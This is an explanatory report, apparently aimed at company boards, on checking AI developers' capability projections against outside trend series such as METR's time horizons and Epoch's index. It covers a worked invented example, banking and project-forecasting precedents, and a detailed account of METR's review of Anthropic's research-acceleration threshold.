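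METR and Epoch use different formulas and mostly different tasks, so a flawed task or a fitting mistake like the one METR corrected in March 2026 is unlikely to create the same false speed-up in both series. The agreement between the two series is useful evidence against that kind of error.

Other errors would affect both series. The two cover many of the same models, so both would rise faster for a while if several developers happened to release unusually strong models within a few months. Both would also overstate overall progress if progress had sped up mainly in programming and other work that a computer can check.

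If the errors in two equally precise estimates have correlation ρ, the average of the two is as precise as the average of 2 ÷ (1 + ρ) independent estimates. At a correlation of 0.7, for example, they count as about 1.2 independent estimates. The true correlation between METR's and Epoch's errors is unknown, but the two sources have enough in common that a board should treat them as closer to one piece of evidence than two.

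The agreement is also fairly loose, since Epoch found a much larger speed-up in its own index than in METR's horizons, and dated the speed-up in its index six months earlier. Together, the series support the claim that progress sped up in 2024 much better than they support any particular estimate of the size of the speed-up.

AISI's cyber time horizons add a little more independent evidence, because the tasks are different and mostly private. But AISI uses METR's method on models from many of the same developers, and software can check the results of hacking tasks too.

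An analyst could make Epoch's index a better check by recalculating it without METR's horizons or any software benchmarks. If the speed-up remained, METR's results and programming skill couldn't fully explain it. The overlap in models would be harder to remove, because both series measure the frontier and so must include the leading models.

Because the series share so much, disagreement between them can be more informative than agreement. If METR's time horizons began growing faster and Epoch's index didn't, the most likely reason would be that they use different tasks or methods. Directors could then ask which set of tasks is closer to the risk that worries them.

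## How to check a company's projection against an outside series

When management tells a board how capable the company's next models will be, a director can calculate what an outside trend implies for the same date and express the difference in months of progress. Months are more useful than hours or index points because directors can compare them with the dates when safeguards are due. The arithmetic takes a few minutes. Most of the work is checking that the two figures measure the same thing and finding out why they differ.

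### The procedure

1. Choose the outside series closest to the risk in question.
2. Restate the company's projection in the units of that series.
3. Measure several released models both ways, to find the usual difference between the two measures.
4. Decide how large a gap will need an explanation, before anyone calculates the gap.
5. Compare the projection with the trend.
6. Find the cause of any gap that is too large.
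7. Record the version of the series, the date of the data, the models included and the year the trend starts.

METR's time horizons are closest to the risk of automated AI research, and AISI's cyber horizons are closest to the risk of hacking. AISI's published results can't support this check for biological weapons because they include no doubling time for those skills. Where two series are available, it's worth using both. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting* (2023), suggested choosing more than one set of past cases for comparison and thinking further if they disagree.

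Restating the projection is easy if the company already forecasts time horizons. If it forecasts a score on its own index, its staff can convert the score using models that have both an index score and a time horizon, but the result may fall outside the outside series' measurable range. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd converted the Mythos model's score on Anthropic's internal index to a 50% horizon of around 40 hours, but the longest task in METR's suite at the time took 30 hours. In such a case, the board can still compare growth rates, but not levels.

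The third step is to find the usual ratio between the two measures, or offset. METR's change of testing software in January 2026 shows why this takes several models. METR ran five models on its original tasks with both the old software and the new:

| Model | Horizon, old software | Horizon, new software | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 59 minutes | 1.05 |
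| o3 | 94 minutes | 78 minutes | 0.83 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 minutes | 164 minutes | 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 270 minutes | 0.93 |

With the new software, GPT-4o's horizon was a third shorter and Claude Sonnet 4.5's was a third longer, so either model alone would give a misleading estimate of the software's effect. The typical effect was small, with a geometric mean of 0.94 across the five ratios.

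A constant offset doesn't affect the comparison, because it changes the level of a company's figures but not their growth. An offset that drifts as models improve distorts the measured growth. For example, horizons grew 31-fold from GPT-4o to Claude Opus 4.5 when measured with the old software and 45-fold with the new. That difference alone would make the doubling time about 10% shorter with the new software, even though the models and tasks were the same.

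Skipping this step can produce large gaps. Naam calculates that horizons estimated from Epoch's index, at 80% success, are 33 times as long as those OpenAI reports for work inside the company and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure describes research tasks that its staff actually handed to AI, while the Epoch estimate comes from benchmark scores. A 33-fold difference would equal 18 months of progress at one doubling every 3.6 months, but a board could not conclude from these two figures that OpenAI was 18 months behind.

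The board should set its tolerance before it sees the gap, because afterwards everyone will be tempted to choose one wide enough to cover it. For a six-month projection, about two months of progress seems reasonable. METR's range for its 131-day doubling time, 107 to 161 days, corresponds to growth of between 2.2-fold and 3.3-fold in six months, and the lower figure is about one month of progress behind the central estimate. New records also come at intervals, and Epoch's index went more than two months without one in the summer of 2026. Longer projections need a wider tolerance, since an error in the growth rate produces twice as large a gap, in months of progress, over a year as over six months.

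The record made in the last step is the baseline for the next check. If the gap shrinks between two board meetings, the directors need to know whether management changed its projection or METR changed its tasks.

### An invented case

The company and figures in this example are invented. Its best model has a 50% time horizon of ten hours, and management expects the horizon to grow 1.5-fold in six months, to 15 hours. The company's measurements of released models are consistently about 10% below METR's, so the two growth rates are comparable. The board has set a tolerance of two months.

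With the doubling time of 3.6 months from METR's November update, horizons grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or 3.2, in six months. The trend would take the company's model to about 32 hours. To express the gap in months, the board needs to know how long the trend takes to produce the growth that management expects:

gap = T − D × log₂ g

Here T is the length of the projection in months, D is the outside doubling time in months and g is the projected growth factor. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, 1.5-fold growth takes 3.6 × log₂ 1.5, or 2.1 months. Management projects that growth over six months, so its projection lags the outside trend by 3.9 months of progress.

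The November figure comes from a new set of tasks, so the board should repeat the calculation with METR's other doubling times:

| Doubling time | METR's source | Trend growth in six months | Time to grow 1.5-fold | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.9 months | Version 1.1, models since 2024 | 4.2-fold | 1.7 months | 4.3 months |
| 3.6 months | November 2026 update | 3.2-fold | 2.1 months | 3.9 months |
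| 4.3 months | Version 1.1, models since 2023 | 2.6-fold | 2.5 months | 3.5 months |
| 7 months | Original suite, models since 2019 | 1.8-fold | 4.1 months | 1.9 months |

Whether the doubling time is 3.6 or 4.3 months hardly affects the result. A faster trend produces more growth, but each doubling then represents fewer months of progress, and the two effects partly cancel. The gap exceeds the tolerance for any doubling time below 6.8 months, so management's projection would pass only if progress returned to roughly its average pace from 2019 to 2025. The projected 1.5-fold growth in six months implies an even slower pace, with a doubling every ten months.

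For the board, the difference affects when safeguards need to be ready. If the company plans to have a safeguard ready when its models reach a 15-hour time horizon, its own projection puts that date in month six. On either of METR's recent trends, its models would reach 15 hours before the end of month three.

### Finding the cause of a gap

A gap this large has four possible causes, and a different test picks out each of them.

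| Possible cause | Test | Result that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| The two measures use different units, tasks or elicitation | Measure the same released models both ways | The same models show different growth on the two measures |
| The company really is ahead of the field or behind it | Compare its released models with its rivals' on the outside series | The company's models have been improving at a different pace |
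| The outside series is faulty | Look at the same period on another series with different tasks | The other series agrees with the company's measurements, and the first one is the exception |
| The projection is faulty | Compare the company's past projections with its own later measurements | The projections missed repeatedly in the same direction |

If the measures differ, staff can often correct for the difference. Suppose the company's horizon rises by only 0.8 of a doubling for each full doubling of METR's. The projected 1.5-fold growth then corresponds to 1.66-fold growth on METR's scale, and the gap shrinks from 3.9 months to 3.4. Elicitation is harder to rule out. The company can run METR's public tasks with its own scaffold and see whether the newest models gain more from the change than the older ones did. If they do, a basic scaffold has been holding down the company's growth rate.

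A company may also be about to fall behind, but its released models won't show it yet. The evidence would be in its plans, such as the computing power it has reserved for training and the date of its next large training run. When staff compare the company with the field, they should leave its own models out of the field's trend.

The outside series is more likely to be at fault when its trend depends on one or two recent models, or when those models are near the limit of what the tasks can measure. A checker can start with the robustness checks and diagnostics appendix in the November update from Kinniment and colleagues. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading any time horizon alongside plots that test whether it measures what it should, especially as evaluators add longer tasks. Developers may also have trained their models on similar work, a concern raised in *How to game the METR plot*,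 so a checker could see whether a model does much worse on new private tasks of the same length.

Comparing a company's past forecasts with its own later measurements can show whether its projections are faulty. This test is useful because it needs no outside data, and errors in METR's tasks can't cause a company to mispredict its own measurements. In the invented case, management forecast 1.6-fold growth for the first half of the previous year and measured 2.9-fold. For the second half, it forecast 1.5-fold and measured 3.0-fold. The projections were too low by a factor of 1.9 on average. Correcting the new projection by the same factor gives 2.9-fold growth, close to the 3.2-fold that METR's trend implies.

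If the other tests show that the company's models have kept pace with its rivals' and that Epoch's index has risen steadily, the most likely explanation for the two misses is that the forecasters keep expecting a slowdown that doesn't come. They could still be right this time, since two misses are not many, but they now have to give a reason for expecting a slowdown.

### Projections below and above the trend

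If a company projects slower progress than the outside trend, the main danger is that its safeguards will be late. Directors should ask what will slow the company down, and whether anyone outside the forecasting team can verify it. "We have moved half our training computers to serving customers until April" is a good answer, because an auditor can check the allocation. A general expectation that progress will slow is much weaker. Early in 2026, *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, which trains models by rewarding successful attempts, took up a sizable share of computing budgets. The argument was plausible, but METR's figure in November still amounted to about tenfold growth a year.

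The directors should also ask what happens if the trend turns out to be right. In the invented case, they would ask whether the safeguard could be ready in month two, and what the company would do if it could not.

A projection above the trend suggests that the company knows something the public doesn't, perhaps from testing an unfinished model or from seeing its AI speed up its research. Directors should ask to see that evidence and find out whether management has brought forward security and safeguards to match. They should also ask whether the company would be far enough ahead of its rivals for its own policy to require a delay. Alternatively, management may have made the projection to impress investors. Directors can test for that by checking whether the risk and finance teams use the same forecast.

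I don't think a board should lower a company's high projection because an outside trend is slower. Public series leave out most unreleased models, so the company has better information about its own near future. Preparing too late is also the worse mistake, because it can leave a dangerous model without adequate safeguards, while preparing too early wastes money and may delay a product. Until management has explained the gap between the two figures, it is safer to plan around the faster one.

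A projection that matches the trend may also need checking. If the forecasters produced it by extending METR's chart, the match is not evidence that they are right.

### Who should do the check

Banks have long had a version of this problem. Dealers estimate the value of the assets they hold and benefit when the estimate is high. The Basel Committee's *Prudent valuation guidance* (2019), part of the international standards for bank supervision, therefore requires independent price verification. Dealers may value their positions daily, but a unit independent of the dealing room has to verify the market prices or valuation model inputs at least once a month.

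The Basel Committee's *Accounting issues* (2026), a chapter of its newer guidelines, describes the separation in more detail. The unit that took the risk should not give final approval to the valuation. The verifying unit should get its prices independently of the trading desk, since a trader who supplies the prices can choose favourable ones. Banks should also set numerical thresholds wherever possible, so that a large enough discrepancy automatically triggers a review of the valuation model, though it doesn't prove that the trader was wrong.

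An AI company can copy most of this. The forecasting team would supply the projection and explain any gap, while someone else would choose the series, obtain the data, set the tolerance and report to the directors. A forecaster using METR's data from January 2026 could have produced one-year projections that differed fourfold just by choosing among published trends, so a team that picks its own comparison can usually find one that matches its projection.

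Internal audit could run the check, as could a risk officer who reports to a board committee. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer would be a poor choice, because the officer and the chief executive together decide whether development goes ahead. An outside evaluator would be more independent but would depend on the company for access. When METR assessed the pace of research at Anthropic in October 2026, the company removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. A board that commissions such a check should make sure it receives the full version.

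An independent checker may also understand too little about elicitation, and so accept a bad explanation or reject a good one. This is more likely at a small company, where the people who best understand how a scaffold affects a score may all work on the forecasting team.

The comparison with banks fails in one important respect, because AI capabilities have no market price. A bank finds out whether it valued a bond correctly when it sells the bond, but an AI company has to wait months to learn whether its projection was right. Using METR's trend is closer to what banks call marking to model, which means calculating or extrapolating a value from market data. The Basel Committee allows this only where market prices can't be used, and considers extra conservatism appropriate. A conservative bank assumes that an asset is worth less, and the equivalent for an AI company's board is to assume that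 capabilities will arrive sooner.

Outside AI series would not score very well by the standards banks apply to their price sources. The Basel Committee tells banks to consider how many independent sources provide a price, how much the prices differ and how recent they are. AI companies' boards have few sources to choose from, many of them cover the same models, and METR's data can be months late. The committee also notes that a bank's board remains responsible when the bank uses an outside pricing service, and the same should hold for an AI company's board that relies on METR or Epoch.

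### Reference class forecasting

Large construction projects are a second precedent. *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes reference class forecasting, which predicts a project's outcome from what happened to similar projects. The forecaster finds a group of comparable projects, works out the distribution of their outcomes, and then places the new project in that distribution.

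Kahneman's experience with a school curriculum in Israel shows the difference that checking a projection against similar cases can make. Members of his team estimated that they would need 18 to 30 months to finish. Kahneman then asked one of them, an expert in curriculum development, to recall similar teams. About 40% had never finished, and the expert could think of none that had taken less than seven years. He had known this when he made his own estimate, but had not used it. The team carried on and finished eight years later.

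Flyvbjerg gives two reasons for such errors. Optimism bias is honestly expecting things to go better than they usually do. Strategic misrepresentation is deliberately misstating costs and benefits to get a project approved. Honest forecasters will welcome past data because it improves their forecasts, but people who misstate figures on purpose aren't trying to be accurate, so Flyvbjerg recommends independent review and penalties for misleading forecasts. A board can't easily tell which problem it has, which is another reason to keep the check away from the forecasting team.

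The British government made the method a routine correction. Its Department for Transport used data on completed railways to advise planners to add 40% to their estimated costs if they could accept an even chance of going over budget, and 57% if they could accept only a one-in-five chance. In 2004 the promoter of Edinburgh's second tram line had added 25% to a base cost of £255 million, for a total of about £320 million. The engineering firm Ove Arup applied the 57% figure instead and got £400 million.

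In *Report for the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2018) put the tram project's eventual overrun at 52% in real terms. This suggests that the promoter's allowance was too small, although it isn't an exact test of Arup's figure, because Arup had examined only the second line. They also explain that an unbiased internal estimate should either match the outside one or come with clear evidence of why this project is more or less risky than the others. If planners adjust the outside figure without objective evidence, they may bring back the bias that the method was meant to remove. A director can apply the same rule to management's explanation of a gap.

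The method needs many past cases, and AI has few. Flyvbjerg and Budzier say that 20 to 30 projects are usually enough to start with, and their own distribution for light railways uses 63. The invented company above had two past projections. METR has data on more models than that, but it counted only 11 in version 1.1 that were the best of their time, and these are successive points on one trend. Railway planners can learn from budget overruns in other countries, but the field has gone through the present stage of AI development only once.

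Flyvbjerg acknowledges that comparable cases are harder to find for new technologies, and that past data may fail to predict outcomes more extreme than any before. For AI, the most worrying such outcome is progress speeding up rapidly as models take over AI research. No earlier case shows how fast progress would become, so a trend can only provide a starting point.

### How extrapolations have fared

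Earlier AI forecasts are the closest thing to a set of past cases. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews a survey in which 421 people, many of them early in their AI careers, predicted what the best scores on five benchmarks would be at the end of 2025. The figures in brackets include results for OpenAI's o3, which some of the forecasters may not have taken into account.

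| Benchmark | Starting score | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, human expert = 1) | 0.60 (0.61) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 55% (71.7%) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (operating a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard maths) | 2% (24%) | 40% | 40.7% |

These forecasts were good overall, although the one for hacking was 20 points too low. Judging by the reasons some respondents gave, this was partly because they didn't extend the existing trend. They also thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on a hacking test.

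The same people's forecasts about risk were worse. They gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, which it did. Many had doubted that models could give non-experts meaningful help with weapons of these kinds. Neither a benchmark trend nor the checking procedure described here would have settled this question.

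Forecasts of time horizons have missed in both directions. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls thinking there were reasonably compelling arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. At the pace he calculated for 2025, one doubling every 135 days, reaching eight hours would take another eight months.

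Cotra's forecast for 2026 was too low. Her median forecast was a time horizon of 24 hours at the end of the year, but she no longer believed it by early March, after METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was imprecise, but Cotra also looked at the individual tasks. Of 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, the model had solved 14 at least once. She then guessed that horizons would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. The horizon reported in November, a work week, is well above her first forecast and well below her second, though METR had changed its tasks by then.

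Her mistake is relevant to boards because she was an experienced forecaster. She had come third in the 2025 survey, knew METR's data well, and had deliberately raised her forecast above the long-run trend, but she still gave too much weight to the slower pace of earlier years. An internal forecasting team could make the same mistake in good faith.

More elaborate models have had similar problems. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, included numerical predictions for 2025. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that progress had run at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. Over six months, that shortfall is about two months of progress, which equals the tolerance in the invented case. The gap in that case was almost twice as large.

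By November 2026 the same group had the opposite problem. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from METR's study of Anthropic that AI was making the company's progress 1.7 times as fast as in the past. This put the speed-up from AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model had given a speed-up of that size by November a chance of under 4%. They looked for the fault in the model but reached no firm conclusion. If Anthropic's forecasters had predicted the speed-up in August, a board that checked their forecast against that model would have dismissed it, even though METR's evidence later supported it.

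## Anthropic's internal index and METR's outside assessment of it

The METR study that surprised the AI Futures Project is part of the most complete public example of a company using an outside data series in its risk reporting. Anthropic copied Epoch's method to track its own models, added a threshold to its safety policy that depends on the pace of progress, and let METR examine the evidence in August 2026. Between April and November, estimates of how fast Anthropic was improving its models ranged from 1.1 to 4.3 times the old pace. Much of that spread came from choices about how to fit the trend.

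### A private copy of Epoch's index

The AECI is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's Capabilities Index. It adds Anthropic's private benchmarks and covers the company's unreleased models. Private benchmarks are useful because a company can write harder tests when it needs them and keep the answers private. But outsiders can't tell whether those tests favour the skills that Anthropic trains its models for.

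AECI scores can't be compared directly with Epoch's, because adding benchmarks changes every model's score. The two indices are also easy to confuse. Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and safety tests, on 7 April, and the next day reworded one section to distinguish its "internal fork of ECI" from the public leaderboard (Anthropic, 2026).

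Ratios of growth rates are easier to compare, and Anthropic's threshold is a ratio of this kind.

### What "double" means in the policy

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy gives two ways to cross its threshold for automated AI research. One is for models to become able to replace all the company's research scientists and engineers, at a cost within a factor of five. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of progress, which has three conditions:

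- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect.
- That pace is also double the fastest it has seen over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that the automation of research or engineering caused much of the doubling, so that a continuing trend would probably bring further acceleration.

According to a footnote, the pace of progress has doubled when one year brings as much progress as two years did before. If a company normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, the combined effect is worth a ninefold increase in scale. Doubling that pace would mean fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold increase (9 × 9). An 18-fold increase would be only 1.3 times the old pace (ln 18 ÷ ln 9). On an index that rises in a straight line, doubling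 the pace means gaining twice as many points a year.

The second condition is harder to meet than a comparison with the average would be. If a company's scores rose by 14 points a year on average but by 17 a year during its best three generations, they would have to rise by 34 points a year to cross the threshold, rather than 28.

Anthropic changed its definition of the threshold twice in 2026, in April and July. Under the July version, the threshold is not crossed if AI tools only make up for a slowdown. For example, if the rate of progress would have halved without AI and AI restored it to its old pace, AI would be doubling the rate of progress, but the index would rise no faster than before. Anthropic excludes this case because the trend might simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The company admits that the threshold "has proven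 difficult to operationalize". A director comparing a statement from April with one from August would need to check which definition each used.

### Estimates from April to October

The first public estimate came with Mythos Preview. According to *Overview: Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, an outline on a personal website, the index's slope had become 1.86 to 4.3 times as steep, depending on the breakpoint, the date the analyst chooses for the change in slope.

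A simplified calculation shows why the date matters so much. A commenter on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of the Mythos Preview results, quotes figures that Anthropic gave soon afterwards. Eight earlier models had followed a line rising by about 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. If the new trend runs straight from the old line to Mythos Preview, then:

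slope ratio = 1 + 5.8 ÷ (13.6 × years since the breakpoint)

Placing the breakpoint two months before Mythos Preview gives a ratio of 3.6, placing it six months before gives 1.9, and placing it a year before gives 1.4. Anthropic fitted lines to several models, so its figures may not match these exactly, but one strong model and a movable breakpoint are enough to produce nearly the whole published range.

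Most of that range lies above two. Anthropic nevertheless concluded that it had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the bend to advances by human researchers. It was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

Claude Opus 4.7 then scored only one point above the old line, within the margin of error. The commenter took this as a sign that Mythos Preview had not sped up Anthropic's research enough to improve the Opus models. This is weak evidence because a new research tool takes time to affect finished models. Opus 4.7 also scored below Mythos Preview, so it set no record and could not change Anthropic's slope ratio.

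In May METR published its review of the February Risk Report, which covered Opus 4.6 and weaker models. METR found that the staff survey was too small, that its questions were too coarse, and that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also objected that the report overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research long before automating all of it. On the report's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed that the risk was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of evidence from after Opus 4.6's release, including its own tests. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report also drew on unpublished internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

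By August, acceleration was the main question. According to SiliconANGLE, the new Risk Report set the threshold at double the pace before AI contributed. Anthropic judged that it had not reached this threshold, but wrote that it was "less confident in this assessment" than before.

METR read a private version of Anthropic's report that was less reassuring than the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that Anthropic publicly described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2", and privately gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private report. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative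 than "less than two".

The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's best guess, but it left out how close that guess was to the threshold. A board could plan very differently for an estimate of 1.3 than for one of 1.97, though both are "not yet" two. In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

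Outside checks in this period still relied largely on the company's own figures. METR (2026) based its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly on 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire answers and an interview, all from Anthropic. METR had ten business days to run a few tests itself, including an open-ended research task and a contest to train a small language model quickly. Anthropic could edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

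Later system cards gave speed-up estimates below two. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in late September, and about 1.7 from the card for a model in the smaller Haiku family.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's study ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's list of what it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz, also includes Anthropic's own analyses of the speed-up and forecasts of a future model's results. Anthropic could turn down requests, and halfway through it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR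 neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models, as Brinsa notes, so it relied on Anthropic's scores for them.

One useful item was the date each model became available to most employees, because it puts models that Anthropic never releases on the same timeline as the others.

Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

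The AECI gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. METR also tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, which stretch or compress parts of the scale, and got values from 1.1 to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well, so the scores alone can't rule out a modest speed-up. METR's confidence in a figure near two therefore depends partly on evidence other than the index.

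The figure of 1.4 for all developers adds to the doubt. METR offered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, in which case part of its apparent acceleration is a correction. Or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models, which would make the comparison across developers the misleading one.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI comes from this guess. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI accounts for 80% of the additional 0.9, or about 0.7.

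Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and that with AI they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. A third favored a factor other than AI, which METR's report redacts, as dprkay (2026) points out in *dprkay's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread.

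### What Anthropic redacted, and why

METR could tell readers whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material, and the conclusions did, because Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that could help its rivals move faster. METR's list of what it couldn't discuss includes important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

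Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions, commercial sensitivity, is plausible, because an estimate of how much a technique improved a model would help a rival decide what to copy. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder and its Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the same grounds. He said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. METR reported the company's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that the public had to rely on METR's judgement more than would be ideal.

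A reader with the redacted pages could have judged METR's reasoning but might still have reached a different figure. METR writes that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also very uncertain.

One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access to companies if it criticised redactions. It isn't obvious which result Anthropic would have preferred. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was urging the industry to slow down.

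### One jump or a faster trend

The 1.9 estimate depends on how the analyst treats Mythos Preview. Anthropic may have made one unusually large advance and then returned to its old pace, or its pace may have risen. Both explanations fit the first model after the change, so only later scores can distinguish them. In the six months after Mythos Preview, scores should rise by another 6.8 points at the old rate of 13.6 points a year, or by 13.6 points at double that rate.

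Mowshowitz considers a single jump a defensible reading of the public models but says the internal ones rule it out. He says recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. METR also answered the single-jump reading by pointing out that the newer internal models kept scoring above what the old slope would predict from the new level, which made a lasting change more plausible.

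Mowshowitz noted in August that "Model 2", the internal model in the August Risk Report, was only 1.5 points ahead of Claude Mythos 5 on the AECI. That lead equals about six weeks of progress at the old rate or three weeks at double the rate, which is too small a difference to separate the two explanations given the noise in the scores. The case for a lasting acceleration therefore depends heavily on a few later models that nobody outside Anthropic has been able to test.

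The trend could also combine a jump with a steeper slope. dprkay, a pseudonymous LessWrong user, had Claude redraw METR's chart with other trend lines. A jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well. When the steeper slope began ten weeks after an early version of that model, to allow time for researchers to benefit from it, the slope was 1.69 times the old one.

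dprkay's fit without any Mythos models raises a further problem. The remaining models, mostly from the Opus family, improved by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos line. Opus models start lower, so at those rates they would soon overtake the larger Mythos models, and one of the two trends must change. Part of the recent Opus growth may be catching up, if Anthropic trains Opus models on the output of Mythos ones. An analyst who included many Opus models could then mistake a temporary gain for a faster underlying pace.

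dprkay's own guess is that METR is right about the current pace, but that the speed-up for much of 2026 was closer to 1.5. The thread also allows that the pattern might be noise, given how wide the error bars are.

These alternatives matter for the threshold. Because the policy's footnote counts all the progress made in a year, a jump counts for twelve months and then drops out. Suppose a year has six months at the old pace, a jump of 5.8 points, and six months at 1.63 times the old pace. The total is 6.8 + 5.8 + 11.1, or 23.7 points, which equals 1.7 years of earlier progress. With the jump but no change in pace, the total would equal 1.4 years. Both fall short of two years, though a somewhat larger jump would bring the first case there.

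### An explanation from the public index

Epoch's public data suggest a cause other than AI assistance. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, responds to METR's report by separating Epoch's trend by company. On this account, the field sped up in 2024 because OpenAI introduced reasoning models first and then held most of the records. The thread finds no such change for Anthropic's models that year, but their slope roughly doubled in late 2025, after which Anthropic took the lead.

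Each company would then have sped up once, by about the same factor. The writer asks why Anthropic's speed-up should not have the same cause as OpenAI's about a year earlier, which was the arrival of large-scale training for reasoning. Few people attributed OpenAI's speed-up to AI assistance, since the coding agents of 2024 were much weaker.

If this is right, the third condition of Anthropic's threshold is probably not met, because automating research would not have caused the doubling. A director would also have reason to doubt the baseline. The policy refers to the fastest pace Anthropic has "observed" without significant AI help, and does not specify whether that includes other companies. If OpenAI's pace after 2024 counts, Anthropic's recent pace may be well short of double.

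METR also thinks factors other than AI mattered a great deal in late 2025, but it disagrees with this explanation about what has kept the pace high since. A new training method could raise the slope for a year or more, as it seems to have done at OpenAI, so a steady slope through 2026 isn't by itself evidence of AI assistance. METR gave reasons for thinking that AI had become the main cause, but Anthropic redacted them.

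### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but had no part in the study and did not see the unredacted version. She argues that capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, and that AI is probably the main reason the faster pace has continued.

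Anthropic's latest public position was more cautious. In August it had judged that it did not meet the threshold, and days before METR's report came out, it said in its securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The gap between "may imminently" and "already" is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates.

The policy's wording supports Cotra better than the numbers do. The policy requires only that Anthropic "observe or expect" a doubling and that AI be a plausible cause, so a company that expects to reach double its old pace has already met the first condition. But METR's central figure on the index is slightly below two. Its baseline is the whole period from March 2024 to October 2025, and Anthropic's fastest three generations may have exceeded that pace. METR also warned that this period may have been unusually slow for Anthropic, which would make the recent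 pace look faster.

Cotra also calculated how much AI must be helping researchers if progress really has doubled. The first step is to work out how much faster algorithms must be improving. In the policy's example, a year's progress grows from 9-fold to 81-fold. If compute still only triples, algorithms must improve 27-fold instead of threefold. Since 27 is 3 × 3 × 3, algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. Cotra's range for this speedup is two to three times.

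Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. In a simple economic model where the two matter equally, tripling the pace with the same computing power requires nine times (3²) as much labour. Cotra's range becomes four to nine times as much labour. She raises her estimate to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace takes more and more effort.

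In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff voted with emoji and rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average, which is close to Cotra's figure. The match doesn't confirm much, because METR treated the polls as very loose evidence and a small change in Cotra's assumptions about computing power would change her figure a lot. Her calculation is more useful as a warning against reading the polls as measures of progress, since researchers who feel 12 times as productive may be improving the models only twice as fast.

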